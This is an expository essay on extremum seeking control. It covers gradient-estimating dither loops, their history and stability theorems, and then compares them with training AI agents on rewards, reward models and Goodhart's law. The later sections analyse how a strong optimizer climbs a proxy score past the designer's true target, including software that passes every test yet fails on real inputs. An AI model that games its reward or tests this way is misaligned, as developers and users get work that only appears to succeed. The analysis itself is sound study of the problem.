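# Extremum Seeking Control and What It Implies for Agents That Optimize a Single Measured Signal

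## How an extremum seeking controller climbs a measured signal

Extremum seeking control finds and holds the setting of a machine or process that maximizes (or minimizes) a measured output, without a mathematical model of the machine or process. The controller adds a small oscillation to the setting, compares it with the resulting changes in the output, and shifts the setting in whichever direction raises the output. Engineers have applied it to engines, solar panels and particle accelerators. Training an AI agent is at least loosely similar, because the training procedure adjusts the agent to raise one number that stands in for something its designers want. Control theorists have proved a good deal about when extremum seeking works and shown how it fails. How much of this applies to AI agents depends on the details of the mechanism.

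### The problem

Most feedback controllers work towards a value set in advance. A thermostat has a set temperature, and the difference between that and the measured temperature gives both the direction and the size of the correction. *Control System* (Draper and Li, 1953), a patent on an engine controller, contrasts a governor, which holds an engine at a fixed speed, with its own controller, which seeks the greatest output available under current conditions. Without a fixed target, a single reading is of little help in choosing a correction. An engine that delivers less than its best torque may be getting too much air or too little, and the torque reading is the same in both cases.

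Tan, Moase and colleagues, in *Extremum Seeking From 1922 To 2010*, state the problem in a general form. There is a plant, which is the control engineer's word for the system under control, with an input u that the controller can set and an output y that it can measure. The plant also has an internal state x, which takes time to respond:

dx/dt = f(x, u), y = h(x)

When u is held constant, x settles to a value that depends only on u, and the output settles too. The steady-state map, J(u), gives the settled output for each constant input. Tan and colleagues assume that this curve has a peak at some input u\*, rising everywhere to the left of u\* and falling everywhere to the right. The designer doesn't need formulas for f, h or J, and doesn't need to know u\* in advance.

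### Once round the loop

The simplest version of the controller, which Tan and colleagues call the minimal algorithm, goes round four steps continuously.

1. The controller holds a current estimate of the best input, û. It adds to û a dither, which is a sine wave of small amplitude a and frequency ω, so that the plant receives u = û + a·sin(ωt).
2. The plant responds, and a sensor returns the output y.
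3. The controller multiplies y by the same sine wave, sin(ωt).
4. An integrator accumulates the product with gain ε/a, and its running total is the updated û.

In one line:

dû/dt = (ε/a) · y · sin(ωt)

The designer chooses only a, ω and the learning gain ε. Many practical versions also contain two filters, which Tan and colleagues leave out to show the mechanism more clearly.

Multiplying y by sin(ωt) and averaging the product shows which way the peak lies. When û is below the peak, the output rises and falls with the dither, so the average is positive. When û is above the peak, the output falls as the dither raises the input, so the average is negative. At the peak, the output falls whichever way the input moves, and the contributions cancel. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, describes this in terms of phase, with the output oscillating in phase with the dither on one side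 of the peak and out of phase on the other.

A Taylor expansion turns this picture into a formula. If the plant settles quickly enough, the output at each moment is close to its settled value, J(û + a·sin(ωt)), and for small a

J(û + a·sin ωt) = J(û) + a·J′(û)·sin ωt + (a²/2)·J″(û)·sin² ωt + …

where J′ is the slope of the curve at û and J″ its curvature. Multiplying by sin(ωt) and dividing by a gives

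J(û)·(sin ωt)/a + J′(û)·sin² ωt + (a/2)·J″(û)·sin³ ωt + …

Now average over one full cycle of the dither. The sine and its cube spend as much of the cycle below zero as above it and average to zero, so the first and third terms vanish. The square is never negative and averages to one half. What remains is ½·J′(û), plus an error that shrinks with a, and the slow motion of the estimate is therefore

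dû/dt ≈ (ε/2) · J′(û)

This is the averaged system. It is gradient ascent: the estimate moves uphill at a speed proportional to the steepness of the slope. The controller contains no device for computing derivatives, and it receives only values of J, yet the correlation with the dither extracts the slope from those values. The a in the denominator of the gain cancels the a in the expansion, which leaves ε to set the pace. (Oliveira multiplies by 2·sin(ωt)/a, which yields the whole slope instead of half of it. The factor of two is a convention and a designer can absorb it into the gain.)

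The derivation makes two approximations. It treats û as fixed during each cycle, which is reasonable only if the controller learns slowly compared with the dither, and it replaces y with the settled output, which is reasonable only if the plant settles quickly compared with the dither. Control theorists call this ordering of speeds time-scale separation. In one simulation by Tan and colleagues, the plant could follow changes up to about 100 radians per second, the dither frequency was 10 radians per second, and ε was 0.001. When they raised ε to 0.01, small oscillations appeared in the estimate because the learning was no longer slow enough relative to the dither.

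Measurement noise does little harm if it is uncorrelated with the dither, because it averages out. But if the sensor picks up a stray oscillation b·sin(ωt) at exactly the dither's frequency, the multiplier processes it in the same way as the response to the dither, and the averaged equation becomes dû/dt = (ε/2)·(J′(û) + b/a). The controller then settles where the slope is −b/a, somewhat to one side of the peak.

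### A worked example

Take the curve J(u) = −(u − 3)², which has its peak at u = 3, and a plant that responds instantly. Because J is quadratic the expansion stops after three terms and is exact. The output, multiplied by the sine and divided by a, is

−(û − 3)²·(sin ωt)/a − 2(û − 3)·sin² ωt − a·sin³ ωt

Only the middle term survives the averaging, and it contributes −(û − 3). The averaged motion is

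dû/dt = −ε(û − 3)

with the solution û(t) − 3 = (û(0) − 3)·exp(−εt). The error shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.72, every 1/ε time units.

Suppose the estimate starts at û = 0, with a = 0.1, ω = 10 and ε = 0.01, so that 1/ε is 100 time units. The averaged estimate reaches about 1.90 after 100 time units, 2.59 after 200, 2.85 after 300 and 2.98 after 500. Progress slows because the slope flattens near the top. The estimate changes slowly compared with the dither, which completes roughly 159 cycles in every 100 time units.

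The true estimate oscillates as it follows this smooth path. At the start the output is about −9, and the first term of the expansion, which averages to zero, makes û swing by about 0.09 either way within each cycle, almost as much as the dither. The swing dies away near the peak because this particular curve has an output of zero there. Adding a constant 1,000 to J would leave the peak where it was, but the swing at the start would grow to nearly 10, and the assumption that û hardly moves during a cycle would no longer hold. One of the two filters in the fuller design, a high-pass filter, deals with this by removing the constant part of the output before the multiplication.

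The input also never stops moving, because the dither continues. After û settles near 3, the plant still receives values between 2.9 and 3.1. Theorems on extremum seeking therefore guarantee practical convergence, which means that the input reaches a neighbourhood of the peak that tuning can make as small as desired.

The stray signal from the previous section also shifts the controller's resting point. Suppose the sensor adds an oscillation in step with the dither, with amplitude b = 0.02, one fifth of the dither amplitude a. The resting point then moves from 3 to 3 + b/(2a) = 3.1, a shift equal to the dither's full amplitude.

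### From a tram to a particle beam

The idea predates the mathematics by most of a century. In 1922 the French engineer Maurice Leblanc described a way to transfer power from an overhead line to a tram without contact. The gap varied as the tram moved, which detuned the circuit, so he proposed a mechanism that would continually adjust an onboard inductance to keep the transferred power at its maximum. Oliveira counts this among the earliest known implementations and identifies in it the essential ingredients of the modern loop, an integrator and a sinusoidal perturbation. Tan and colleagues are more cautious about whether anyone built it, noting that Leblanc's paper contains neither analysis nor practical evaluation.

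Soviet engineers worked on the problem during the Second World War. Charles Stark Draper and Yao T. Li introduced it to English-speaking engineers in a 1951 paper on choosing ignition timing for maximum engine power. Their patent, filed in 1950, uses the air supply as the main input and ignition timing as a second. One of its three designs implements the loop described above in hardware. A solenoid shakes the throttle slightly, and a dynamometer on the shaft measures torque. A filter passes only the part of the torque signal at the test frequency, a circuit multiplies that part by the test signal, and an integrator smooths the product and drives the throttle motor. Draper and Li also saw that the engine had to be able to follow the test signal, which should be faster than changes in operating conditions, such as altitude, but slower than engine noise. For very noisy systems they preferred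 a cruder design that pushes the input one way until the output falls a set distance below its best reading, then reverses.

They could not supply a proof. According to the patent, analysis by conventional theory was "difficult if not impossible" because the device operates exactly where the relation between input and output bends. Others still built such devices. *Control System to Optimize Engine Power* (Schweitzer, Volz and DeLuca, 1966) describes one that oscillated an engine setting between narrow limits and sensed minute accelerations, so that the engine continuously corrected its own setting. But the field lacked clear definitions and a systematic way to design such controllers, and critics complained of this as early as 1960. A 1958 article, which Oliveira revisits, predicted that the method would become impractically slow for systems with many adjustable parameters. From about 1970,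 most research on adaptive control turned to other approaches.

The revival dates from 2000, when Miroslav Krstić and Hsin-Hsiung Wang published the first rigorous stability analysis of the classic scheme. They combined averaging, as in the derivation above, with singular perturbation theory, a technique for systems in which some parts move much faster than others. Tan and colleagues estimated that the following decade produced more publications on extremum seeking than all the years before it. Their Google Scholar search found 990 publications from 1960 to 2010. Oliveira puts the total at well over twenty thousand by 2026, presumably based on a wider search.

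Solar power is a standard application of extremum seeking. The power from a panel peaks at one operating point, which shifts with sunlight and temperature. *Unbiased Extremum Seeking for MPPT in Photovoltaic Systems* (2025) lists controllers that track this point, some designed for panels in partial shade. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Extremum Seeking Control*, an abstract for a talk, names wind turbines and prosthetic devices as other applications.

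Extremum seeking suits particle accelerators well because their best settings drift and nobody has an exact model of the machines. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), operators have used it to raise the pulse energy of free-electron lasers and to steer beams. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026), Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues adjusted the radio-frequency settings of a linear accelerator at Los Alamos. They began with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to earlier readings and simulations to choose the next setting, then switched to extremum seeking for local improvement. Particle losses at the end of the accelerator fell by about a quarter.

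The most detailed operating record comes from CERN. Some protons leaving its Super Proton Synchrotron strike the wires of a device called the septum and make it radioactive, so an array of three bent silicon crystals deflects many of them away from the wires. In *Design and Operation of a 3-Crystal Multi-Volume Reflection Array for Loss Reduction*, Velotti, Bay and colleagues (2026) report that an extremum seeking controller adjusted the array's position and angle on the production beam from June to August 2026. The controller dithers the two inputs at different frequencies so that one loss reading can guide both, as Draper and Li had already proposed. Unlike in the minimal loop, the measured loss shifts the phase of the dither, but on average the inputs still move toward lower loss. Over the first month, the median loss was lower by a factor of 3.6 than before CERN used such crystals. Most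 of this reduction came from the crystals. In a test in May, switching the controller on lowered the median only from 0.27 to 0.26 of the level before crystals, while the standard deviation between extractions fell from 0.098 to 0.054. The controller mainly kept the array near a good setting, although the two phases of the test ran one after the other and a steadier machine may explain part of the difference.

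### Proxy and target

From here on, the proxy is the measured signal J that the controller climbs, and the target V is the quantity the designer wants to raise. The equation for û contains J but not V, so the controller behaves the same way whether or not the two agree.

In Leblanc's tram, the measured signal and the goal were the same, because he wanted maximum power transfer and his mechanism was meant to maximize power. They differ slightly for an engine, where the pilot wants good performance and the controller needs a quantity that measures it. Draper and Li remark that the output to optimize is "to some extent a matter of choice". They say that torque or power will usually serve as the measure, and that speed is a convenient substitute for an aircraft engine in steady conditions.

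At CERN the proxy differed measurably from the target. The controller's proxy is the loss that six monitors record around the septum. The target is broader, since a proton that misses the septum can still hit something further along. Velotti and colleagues therefore calculated a second figure, outside the control loop, which rewards protecting the septum and penalizes any extra loss at 103 other monitors. In May 2026 the loss at those other monitors was 0.96 of its level without crystals, so the improvement at the septum had not increased loss in the surrounding machine. The six-monitor signal alone could not have shown this.

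### Policy, reward and reward model

The corresponding terms for AI agents come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by scoring its behaviour. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. A chess program's policy takes a position and returns a move, while a language model's policy takes the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The rule is stored in the model's weights, which are often billions of numbers, and training the policy means changing those numbers.

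A reward is the number that the training procedure gives to an agent's behaviour. The procedure lets the agent act, records the reward, and changes the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Sometimes a short program can compute the reward. When the task is to write software, the reward may be the share of a fixed set of tests that the software passes.

For many tasks nobody can write such a program, because nobody can state in code what makes a summary helpful or an answer considerate. Developers then often train a reward model, a second network whose output is a score. People look at pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the second network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formulation, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is

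1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that equal scores mean even odds and a widening gap means growing confidence. Training then adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. After that the network takes the place of the people, and the policy trains against its scores on far more answers than anyone has read.

In the terms used for controllers, the reward is the proxy J, and the target V is whatever the developers hoped to get by raising J. When the reward comes from a reward model, J can differ from V for two reasons. People comparing answers may prefer a worse one, perhaps because it sounds more confident, and the reward model may mispredict what people would prefer, especially for answers unlike those in its training data. Test-based rewards don't need a reward model, but J and V can still differ, because a program that passes every test but fails on real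 inputs has a high J and a low V.

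## The case that a well-tuned climber reaches the peak

A gap between J and V matters only if the controller climbs J. Control theorists have good grounds for saying that it does, because they have proved that the loop ends up near the peak whenever certain conditions hold. Tan and colleagues judged in 2010 that the assumptions are "easily satisfied and verified" in many applications. Oliveira goes further in *Extremum Seeking Control*, suggesting that the method may become "one of the mechanisms through which intelligent systems acquire mathematical reliability", though he lists rigorous guarantees for more sophisticated learning systems among the remaining challenges.

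### What the plant has to be like

*On non-local stability properties of extremum seeking control* (Tan, Nešić and Mareels, 2006) in effect assumes the following about a plant dx/dt = f(x, u), y = h(x) whose input the controller sets directly.

1. Each constant input has exactly one steady state. There is a function ℓ such that f(x, u) = 0 if and only if x = ℓ(u).
2. The plant is stable. For every constant u, the state x settles to ℓ(u) from any starting state, and a single bound on the settling covers all values of u.
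3. The steady-state map J(u) = h(ℓ(u)) has a single peak at u\*. In symbols, J′(u\*) = 0, J″(u\*) < 0, and J′(u\* + ζ)·ζ < 0 for every ζ ≠ 0.

The last inequality means that the curve rises to the left of the peak and falls to its right, so a controller that follows the slope can stop only at the peak.

An engineer can partly check that the plant settles, and that it always settles to the same place, by holding the input at several values and watching. It is harder to check that there is a single peak, because that depends on the whole curve, and an engineer who had already measured the whole curve would have less need for a controller to find the peak. Engineers therefore usually have to rely on physical knowledge of the plant. The slope condition doesn't have to hold everywhere, though. Tan, Nešić and Mareels point out that if the peak is isolated and the curve smooth, the condition always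 holds in some region around the peak, so the conclusion holds there. Outside that region, the controller may settle at a lower peak.

### A proof for starts close to the peak

*Stability of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear dynamic systems* (Krstić and Wang, 2000) proves convergence when the search starts near the peak. Earlier theory had treated the plant as a fixed curve, at most with a linear system attached. The 1997 conference version of Krstić and Wang's work, *Design and stability analysis of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear systems*, already allowed the plant to be a general nonlinear dynamic system.

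The proof justifies the two approximations made earlier, using singular perturbation theory for the plant and averaging theory for the estimate. Krstić and Wang then study the averaged equation near the peak with a Taylor expansion. For the minimal loop of the previous section, with e = û − u\* and the cubic term of the expansion kept, the calculation gives

de/dt ≈ ε·[½·J″(u\*)·e + (a²/16)·J‴(u\*)]

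The curvature J″(u\*) is negative, so e shrinks exponentially towards the value that makes the bracket zero:

e = −a²·J‴(u\*) / (8·J″(u\*))

This offset is small and lies on the side where the curve falls more gently. It scales with the square of the dither amplitude, so halving the amplitude cuts the offset to a quarter. For a symmetric curve such as −(u − 3)², the offset is zero.

Two general theorems extend the conclusion to the real loop. The first applies if the averaged system has an exponentially stable resting point and the oscillation is fast enough compared with the learning. The original equation then has a small periodic motion close to that point, and the system converges to this motion from nearby starting points. A similar second theorem extends the result to include the plant's dynamics, provided that they are fast enough.

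The theorem covers only nearby starting points, those within a domain of attraction whose size it doesn't indicate. Engineers often want a controller because the system is far from its best setting, and in that case they can't tell whether the theorem applies.

### From nearby starts to any bounded region

Tan, Nešić and Mareels removed this restriction for plants that meet the three assumptions above. Their learning gain, in the notation of the minimal loop, is ε = K·a²·δ·ω, where K is a fixed constant, a, δ and ω are small, and δ makes learning slow compared with the dither. Let z(t) be the combined distance of the plant state and the estimate from their values at the optimum. Their theorem is as follows.

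For every starting radius Δ > 0 and every final error ν > 0, there are thresholds a\* and δ\* such that, for any a below a\* and any δ below δ\*, there is a dither frequency ω with which every start satisfying |z(0)| ≤ Δ obeys

|z(t)| ≤ β(|z(0)|, a²δω·t) + ν for all t ≥ 0

The function β bounds the transient. It depends on the initial distance but, for any fixed initial distance, falls to zero as its second argument grows, so eventually only ν remains.

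The engineer first chooses how far from the peak the loop may start, Δ, and how close it must finish, ν. Δ can be as large as the engineer likes and ν as small, and the theorem guarantees that some settings achieve both. It doesn't guarantee one setting that works from every start. Control theorists therefore call the property semi-global practical stability. It is "semi-global" because the starting region can be any size but the engineer must fix it before tuning, and "practical" because the loop is guaranteed only to finish within ν of the peak.

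The tuning has to depend on the region of starting points because the controller multiplies the dither by the output. On the curve −(u − 3)², the output is −10,000 when the estimate û is 100 units from the peak, and a gain that moves û gently near the peak makes it swing violently at that distance. A smaller gain fixes this for that starting distance, but the same problem would return at a still greater one.

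The theorem allows a and δ to be anywhere below their thresholds, but the right ω may depend on which values the engineer picked. Tan, Nešić and Mareels trace this to the feedback between plant and controller. When the dither is very small, the response that carries the slope is small too, and any output left over from an unsettled plant can mask it. A slower dither gives the plant more time to settle. Under stronger assumptions, which limit how much the plant and the controller can amplify each other's errors, they prove that one threshold for ω works for all small a and δ. They don't know whether any loop needs ω to be tuned to the chosen a and δ. In his overview *Extremum Seeking Control*, Nešić turns the theorem into a tuning recipe, which is to reduce a and δ sufficiently, hold them there, and then reduce ω.

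Later work extended the guarantee. The 2010 survey by Tan and colleagues includes a version in which the engineer also specifies a bound on the measurement disturbance. The disturbance may be large as long as it is uncorrelated with the dither. *Non-local stability of a multi-variable extremum-seeking scheme* (Moase, Tan and colleagues, 2011) covers plants with several inputs and one output.

### Three speeds, and what they cost

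Time-scale separation in the theorem means that the plant settles fastest, the dither is slower, and the learning is slowest. If the plant settles in about one unit of time, each dither cycle takes on the order of 1/ω units and the learning takes on the order of 1/(a²δω). When a, δ and ω are all 0.1, and K and the curvature of J are both near one, the learning takes about 10,000 times as long as the plant takes to settle.

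Guaranteeing a larger domain of attraction generally means making a, δ and ω smaller, which slows convergence because their product sets its speed. Nešić regards this trade-off as one of the main findings.

Karafyllis and Krstić (2026), in *On the Existence of Periodic Solutions with Applications to Extremum-Seeking*, studied the minimal loop, with one input and a plant that responds instantly. They proved that every bounded solution tends to a periodic one, so the loop can't wander for ever in a more complicated pattern. They also proved, with explicit bounds, that if the curve has a single peak with non-zero curvature and the dither and gain are small enough, one periodic solution close to the optimum attracts every solution that starts within a distance R. Their proofs don't invoke averaging theorems, although the one behind the explicit bounds borrows a change of variables from the standard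 proof of such a theorem.

For the worked example of the previous section, J(u) = −(u − 3)², their inequalities guarantee convergence from every start within R = 3 of the peak if the ratio ε/(aω) is below

πa² / (128·(R + 1)²·(6R + 4 + a))

With a = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Doubling R to 6 lowers it by a factor of about 5.6 and slows the loop's learning by the same factor.

But the worked example used a ratio of 0.01, more than 14,000 times the guaranteed value, and it converged in a few hundred time units. At the guaranteed gain, the error would take about 2.3 million dither cycles to shrink by a factor of e, compared with 159 in the example. The bound is sufficient but far from necessary. The theorems chiefly establish that a good tuning exists and in which direction to adjust each parameter, and engineers find the actual values by trial. McNamee, Nili Ahmadabadi and Krstić (2025),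 in *Extremum Seeking (ES) is Practically Stable Whenever Model-Based ES is Stable*, remark that engineers often tune in the reverse of the order used in the proofs. In the procedure they describe, an engineer first chooses a dither amplitude and a frequency that the hardware can support, then sets the gains, and checks the final error last.

### A loop that fails when it learns too fast

Tan, Nešić and Mareels simulated the plant

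dx/dt = −x + u² + 4u, y = −(x + 4)²

For constant u, the state x settles to u² + 4u, so the steady-state map is J(u) = −(u² + 4u + 4)² = −(u + 2)⁴. Its peak is at u = −2, where x = −4 and y = 0. The plant started at x = 2 and the estimate at û = 0, with K = 4.

With a = 0.3, δ = 0.5 and ω = 0.5, the loop converged to a neighbourhood of the optimum. Doubling a to 0.6 made it converge faster, but to a much larger neighbourhood. Lowering ω to 0.1 slowed convergence but reduced the final error. Raising δ from 0.25 to 0.75 sped the loop up considerably, but the loop was unstable at δ = 1.40 and above.

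The plant and its peak are the same at δ = 0.75 and δ = 1.40, and only the learning speed differs. In terms of the minimal loop, ε rises from 0.135 to 0.252 while the dither frequency stays at 0.5. The theorem implies that low enough settings will work for a given starting region, but an engineer who doesn't know f and h can't calculate that trouble begins at 1.40.

The example departs from the theorem in one respect. A fourth-power curve is completely flat at its top, with J″(u\*) = 0, whereas the single-peak assumption requires negative curvature. The loop converges anyway because the dither samples the curve on both sides. Averaging over a full cycle with the fourth power kept, and writing e = û + 2, gives

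de/dt = −ε·(2e³ + 1.5·a²·e)

True gradient ascent would have only the e³ term and would become very slow near the peak. The extra term, which comes from the width of the dither, keeps moving the estimate toward the peak. So the stated conditions are stricter than some loops need.

### Faster, or all the way to the peak

The basic loop has two limitations an engineer might want to remove. Its speed depends on the curvature of an unknown curve, and it never quite reaches the optimum.

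Near the peak, the error shrinks at a rate of ε·|J″(u\*)|/2. A designer who doesn't know J″ can't choose this rate. With several inputs the problem is worse, because a ridge that is 100 times more curved across than along makes the loop 100 times slower along it. Newton-based schemes deal with this by estimating the curvature as well as the slope and dividing one by the other. For one input, multiplying the output by (16/a²)·(sin² ωt − ½) and averaging gives approximately J″, by the same kind of calculation that extracted the slope. In a scheme that seeks a minimum, a second equation turns this estimate, H, into an estimate Γ of 1/J″:

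dΓ/dt = ω_l·(Γ − H·Γ²)

where ω_l sets how quickly Γ adapts. The controller then moves û in proportion to Γ times the estimated slope, and near the minimum the designer's gain alone fixes the rate of convergence.

The faster method can also fail in a new way. Before averaging, H is negative for part of every dither cycle, even on a perfectly bowl-shaped curve, and during that part the equation above drives Γ upwards in proportion to its square. McNamee and colleagues show that for J(u) = 1 + u², a large enough starting value of Γ goes to infinity within an eighth of a dither cycle. A faster dither raises the starting value at which this happens, so tuning can still prevent it for any bounded set of starting conditions. Oliveira describes another way to gain speed, which uses the direction of the estimated slope but not its size. The averaged motion then reaches the optimum in finite time,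 though the actual input still ends up only in a small neighbourhood of it.

The dither has to fade for the input to reach the exact optimum. *Exponential and Prescribed-Time Extremum Seeking with Unbiased Convergence* (Yilmaz, Diagne and Krstić, 2024) presents a design in which the dither's amplitude decays exponentially while the signal that multiplies the output grows, which keeps the slope estimate on the right scale. The input converges exponentially to the exact optimum, and a second design gets it there by a deadline the user sets. *Asymptotic, Exponential, and Prescribed-Time Unbiasing in Seeking of Time-Varying Extrema* (Yilmaz, Diagne and Krstić, 2024) extends the approach to an optimum that moves. These designs let the user choose the convergence rate without Newton's method.

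Mark Haring's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Extremum Seeking Control*, contains perhaps the most sweeping guarantee of this kind. Haring lets the dither's amplitude, its frequency and the other tuning parameters all decay to zero over time. For general nonlinear plants that satisfy certain assumptions, he proves convergence to the exact optimum from every starting point, which is a stronger result than semi-global practical stability. He also shows that a single decay schedule can work for all such plants.

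A stray sensor oscillation in step with the dither shifts the minimal loop's resting point, and the shift grows as the dither amplitude a fades. Exact convergence by fading the dither therefore requires a cleaner sensor signal than practical convergence does. A controller whose gains have decayed almost to zero will also respond very slowly if the optimum later moves.

### Fast dithers and Lie brackets

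Another line of analysis deals with loops in which the dither is both fast and strong. A simple example, with constants α and k, is

du/dt = √ω·[α·cos(ωt) + k·J(u)·sin(ωt)]

The cosine term pushes the input back and forth by about α/√ω, so the visible oscillation shrinks as the frequency rises. The sine term also pushes it back and forth, but with a strength that depends on J. Because the two terms are out of phase, the forward and backward J-dependent pushes occur at slightly different inputs, where J has different values, and they don't quite cancel. Each cycle therefore leaves a small net movement. Mathematicians call the general form of this movement a Lie bracket, which is the displacement that remains when a system follows one motion, then another, then undoes each in the same order. Here it gives an average velocity of (kα/2)·J′(u), which is gradient ascent again.

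The designer can tune the loop mostly through one parameter, since raising ω both shrinks the oscillation and brings the loop closer to its gradient limit. The method also extends to more elaborate climbers. *Lie bracket approximations of RMSprop for Extremum Seeking Control* (2026) proves that a seeker modelled on RMSprop is practically stable at the optimum for all sufficiently high dither frequencies. RMSprop is an algorithm for training neural networks that divides each component of the slope by a running average of its recent size.

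Smoothness of the curve matters less than the derivations so far suggest. The average of J(u + a·sin ωt)·sin ωt over a cycle exists even if J has corners, and Tan and colleagues showed in simulation that a loop with a = 0.1 settles within roughly 0.1 of a peak with a corner. *Multivariable Extremum Seeking for Locally Lipschitz Objectives* (2026) handles several inputs and allows the curve to have corners, but not jumps or infinitely steep parts. It relies on a general result that the real loop is practically stable if its trajectories stay close to those of a limiting system over every finite stretch of time and the limiting system converges from every start.

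### One theorem for many designs

Until recently, each new kind of seeker tended to need its own stability proof, and sometimes a new analysis for each choice of dither. McNamee and colleagues proved a theorem that covers many of them together. It relates a model-free seeker, which estimates the derivatives of J by dithering, to its model-based version, an idealized loop that receives the true derivatives. If the model-based version converges from every starting point, the model-free version is semi-globally practically stable, given a small enough dither amplitude and a high enough dither frequency.

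In practice, an engineer can prove convergence for the ideal algorithm, which is often much easier, and then add the dither. Earlier general frameworks required the derivative estimator to run at its own speed, between those of the dither and the learning. The new theorem removes this requirement, so the learning can run faster on the same hardware. McNamee and colleagues construct cases where the averaged system has an unstable resting point for every dither amplitude, but the theorem still holds and the trajectories end up close to the optimum.

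Besides stability of the ideal version, the theorem requires the averaged system to approach the ideal one uniformly on every bounded region as the dither shrinks, which the usual ways of estimating derivatives ensure. The average must also settle at the same rate whenever one starts measuring it. McNamee and colleagues show why this second condition is needed, using a system that a disturbance pushes towards 1 in bursts. The k-th burst begins at time k³ and lasts for k units. The bursts become so rare that the disturbance's long-run average is zero, so the averaged system rests at zero. But the bursts also keep getting longer, and eventually each one is long enough to push the state nearly to 1.

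The theorem can also be used to design a safer loop. If the controller multiplies the dither by tanh(J) instead of J, its speed has a fixed limit, because tanh never exceeds 1 in size, so the estimate can't reach infinity in finite time. The ideal version still follows the slope, scaled by 1/cosh²(J). This factor is tiny when J is large, about 8 × 10⁻⁹ at J = 10, so here too the safer design is slower.

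The theorem is suggestive for AI training, but it applies only to outputs that respond to the input immediately, with no plant dynamics in between. It can cover suitably smoothed, continuous-time relatives of RMSprop and of Adam, another standard algorithm for training neural networks. McNamee and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it covers the discrete algorithms.

### The peak of J

Every guarantee above concerns the peak of the measured signal, and V does not appear in any of the assumptions or conclusions. Tan and colleagues do require the steady-state curve to have a "desired extremum", but their proof does not depend on the extremum being desired.

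In the worked example, the loop climbs J(u) = −(u − 3)² from an initial estimate of û = 0. Suppose the designer actually wants to raise V(u) = −(u − 1)². The loop still satisfies every assumption and converges as before. V rises from −1 to its maximum of 0 at about 41 time units, when the averaged estimate passes 1. It is back to −1 at about 110 units, and then falls towards −4 as J approaches its peak.

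A guarantee about V needs a further premise connecting V to J. Suppose their peaks are a distance d apart, the input ends within ν of J's peak, and the second derivative of V never exceeds c in magnitude. Then V ends at most ½·c·(d + ν)² below its maximum. Better tuning can make ν arbitrarily small, but it doesn't change d.

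## The case that climbing a proxy eventually loses the target

If V and J peak in different places, the theorems guaranteeing that a well-tuned loop reaches J's peak also guarantee that it won't stay at V's, and better tuning makes this more certain. Critics of single-score training argue that AI agents are normally in this position because nobody can write down everything a designer wants. They say the score therefore differs from the goal somewhere, and that a strong enough optimizer will find the difference.

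### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The measured signal is J = V + e, where V is the target and e is an error. Noise that is uncorrelated with the dither averages out. Tan and colleagues' condition is that sin(ωt)·d(t) should have a long-run average of zero, where d(t) is a bounded disturbance that varies with time but not with the input. An average of order a² is also harmless, because the gain ε/a turns it into a term of order a, which vanishes as the dither amplitude a shrinks.

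An error that depends on the input behaves differently. The dither moves the input, so it moves the error as well:

e(û + a·sin ωt) ≈ e(û) + a·e′(û)·sin ωt

The second term oscillates in step with the dither. Its average product with sin(ωt) is a·e′(û)/2, which is of order a and so breaks even the relaxed condition. The averaged motion becomes

dû/dt ≈ (ε/2)·[V′(û) + e′(û)]

and the loop climbs V + e. Retuning doesn't help. A larger dither reduces the shift that a stray sensor oscillation of fixed amplitude causes. But an input-dependent error acts like a stray oscillation of amplitude a·e′(û), which grows in proportion to the dither, so the shift remains whatever amplitude the engineer picks.

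### Two peaks

Take J = −(u − 3)² again, and let V = −(u − 2)². The error J − V = 2u − 5 has slope 2. Starting from û = 0 with gain ε = 0.01, as before, the averaged estimate is still 3 − 3·exp(−εt). V rises from −4 to its maximum of 0 when û passes 2, at t = ln 3/ε ≈ 110, then falls towards −1. J rises from −9 towards 0 the whole time, so an operator watching J sees nothing unusual at t = 110.

A designer would have had no warning from earlier data either. At inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between J and V is 0.999, but between 2 and 3 it is −0.875.

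V still ends three units above its starting value. In the previous section's example, where V peaked at 1, it ended three units below. Showing that optimization leaves the designer worse off than before therefore takes more evidence than showing that it passes the best value of V.

The chain rule shows when V rises. Along the averaged path,

dV/dt = V′(û)·dû/dt ≈ (ε/2)·V′(û)·J′(û)

so V rises only while the slopes of J and V have the same sign. With several inputs that share the same gain, the product becomes the inner product ∇V·∇J, which is positive when the two uphill directions are less than 90° apart. Since J = V + e,

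∇V·∇J = |∇V|² + ∇V·∇e

and V certainly rises wherever the error is less steep than the target. Close to V's peak the target is nearly flat, so even a slight slope in the error can carry the loop past it.

For some proxies the slopes never conflict. If J is an increasing function of V, like a sensor that distorts the scale but preserves the order, then ∇V·∇J is never negative. With one input, the slopes also never conflict if both curves have a single peak at the same point. With several inputs, a shared peak isn't enough. For example, J = −(x² + 100y²) and V = −(x² + (x + y)²) both peak at x = y = 0. Starting from x = 1, y = −0.1, the loop first drives y toward 0 because J is so steep in that direction, and V falls from −1.81 to about −1.90 before it climbs to 0.

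An increasing function of V can also mislead when outcomes are uncertain, because training usually raises the average of J. Suppose J = V². An even gamble between V = 0 and V = 10 has an average J of 50, while a guaranteed V = 6 has a J of 36, so training selects the gamble even though its average V is 5. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that only rescaled copies of the true reward are safe to optimize in every case.

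### Four mechanisms

The general name for such failures is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

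Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Selecting the candidates with the highest J also selects for high e. If V and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, candidates with a given J have an average V of J/2. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but the chosen candidates are still better than average. Each candidate's error stays the same at every measurement, unlike the noise that an extremum seeking loop averages away.

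In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves the system into a region where the old relation between J and V no longer holds. The two-peak example is one case. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built to measure.

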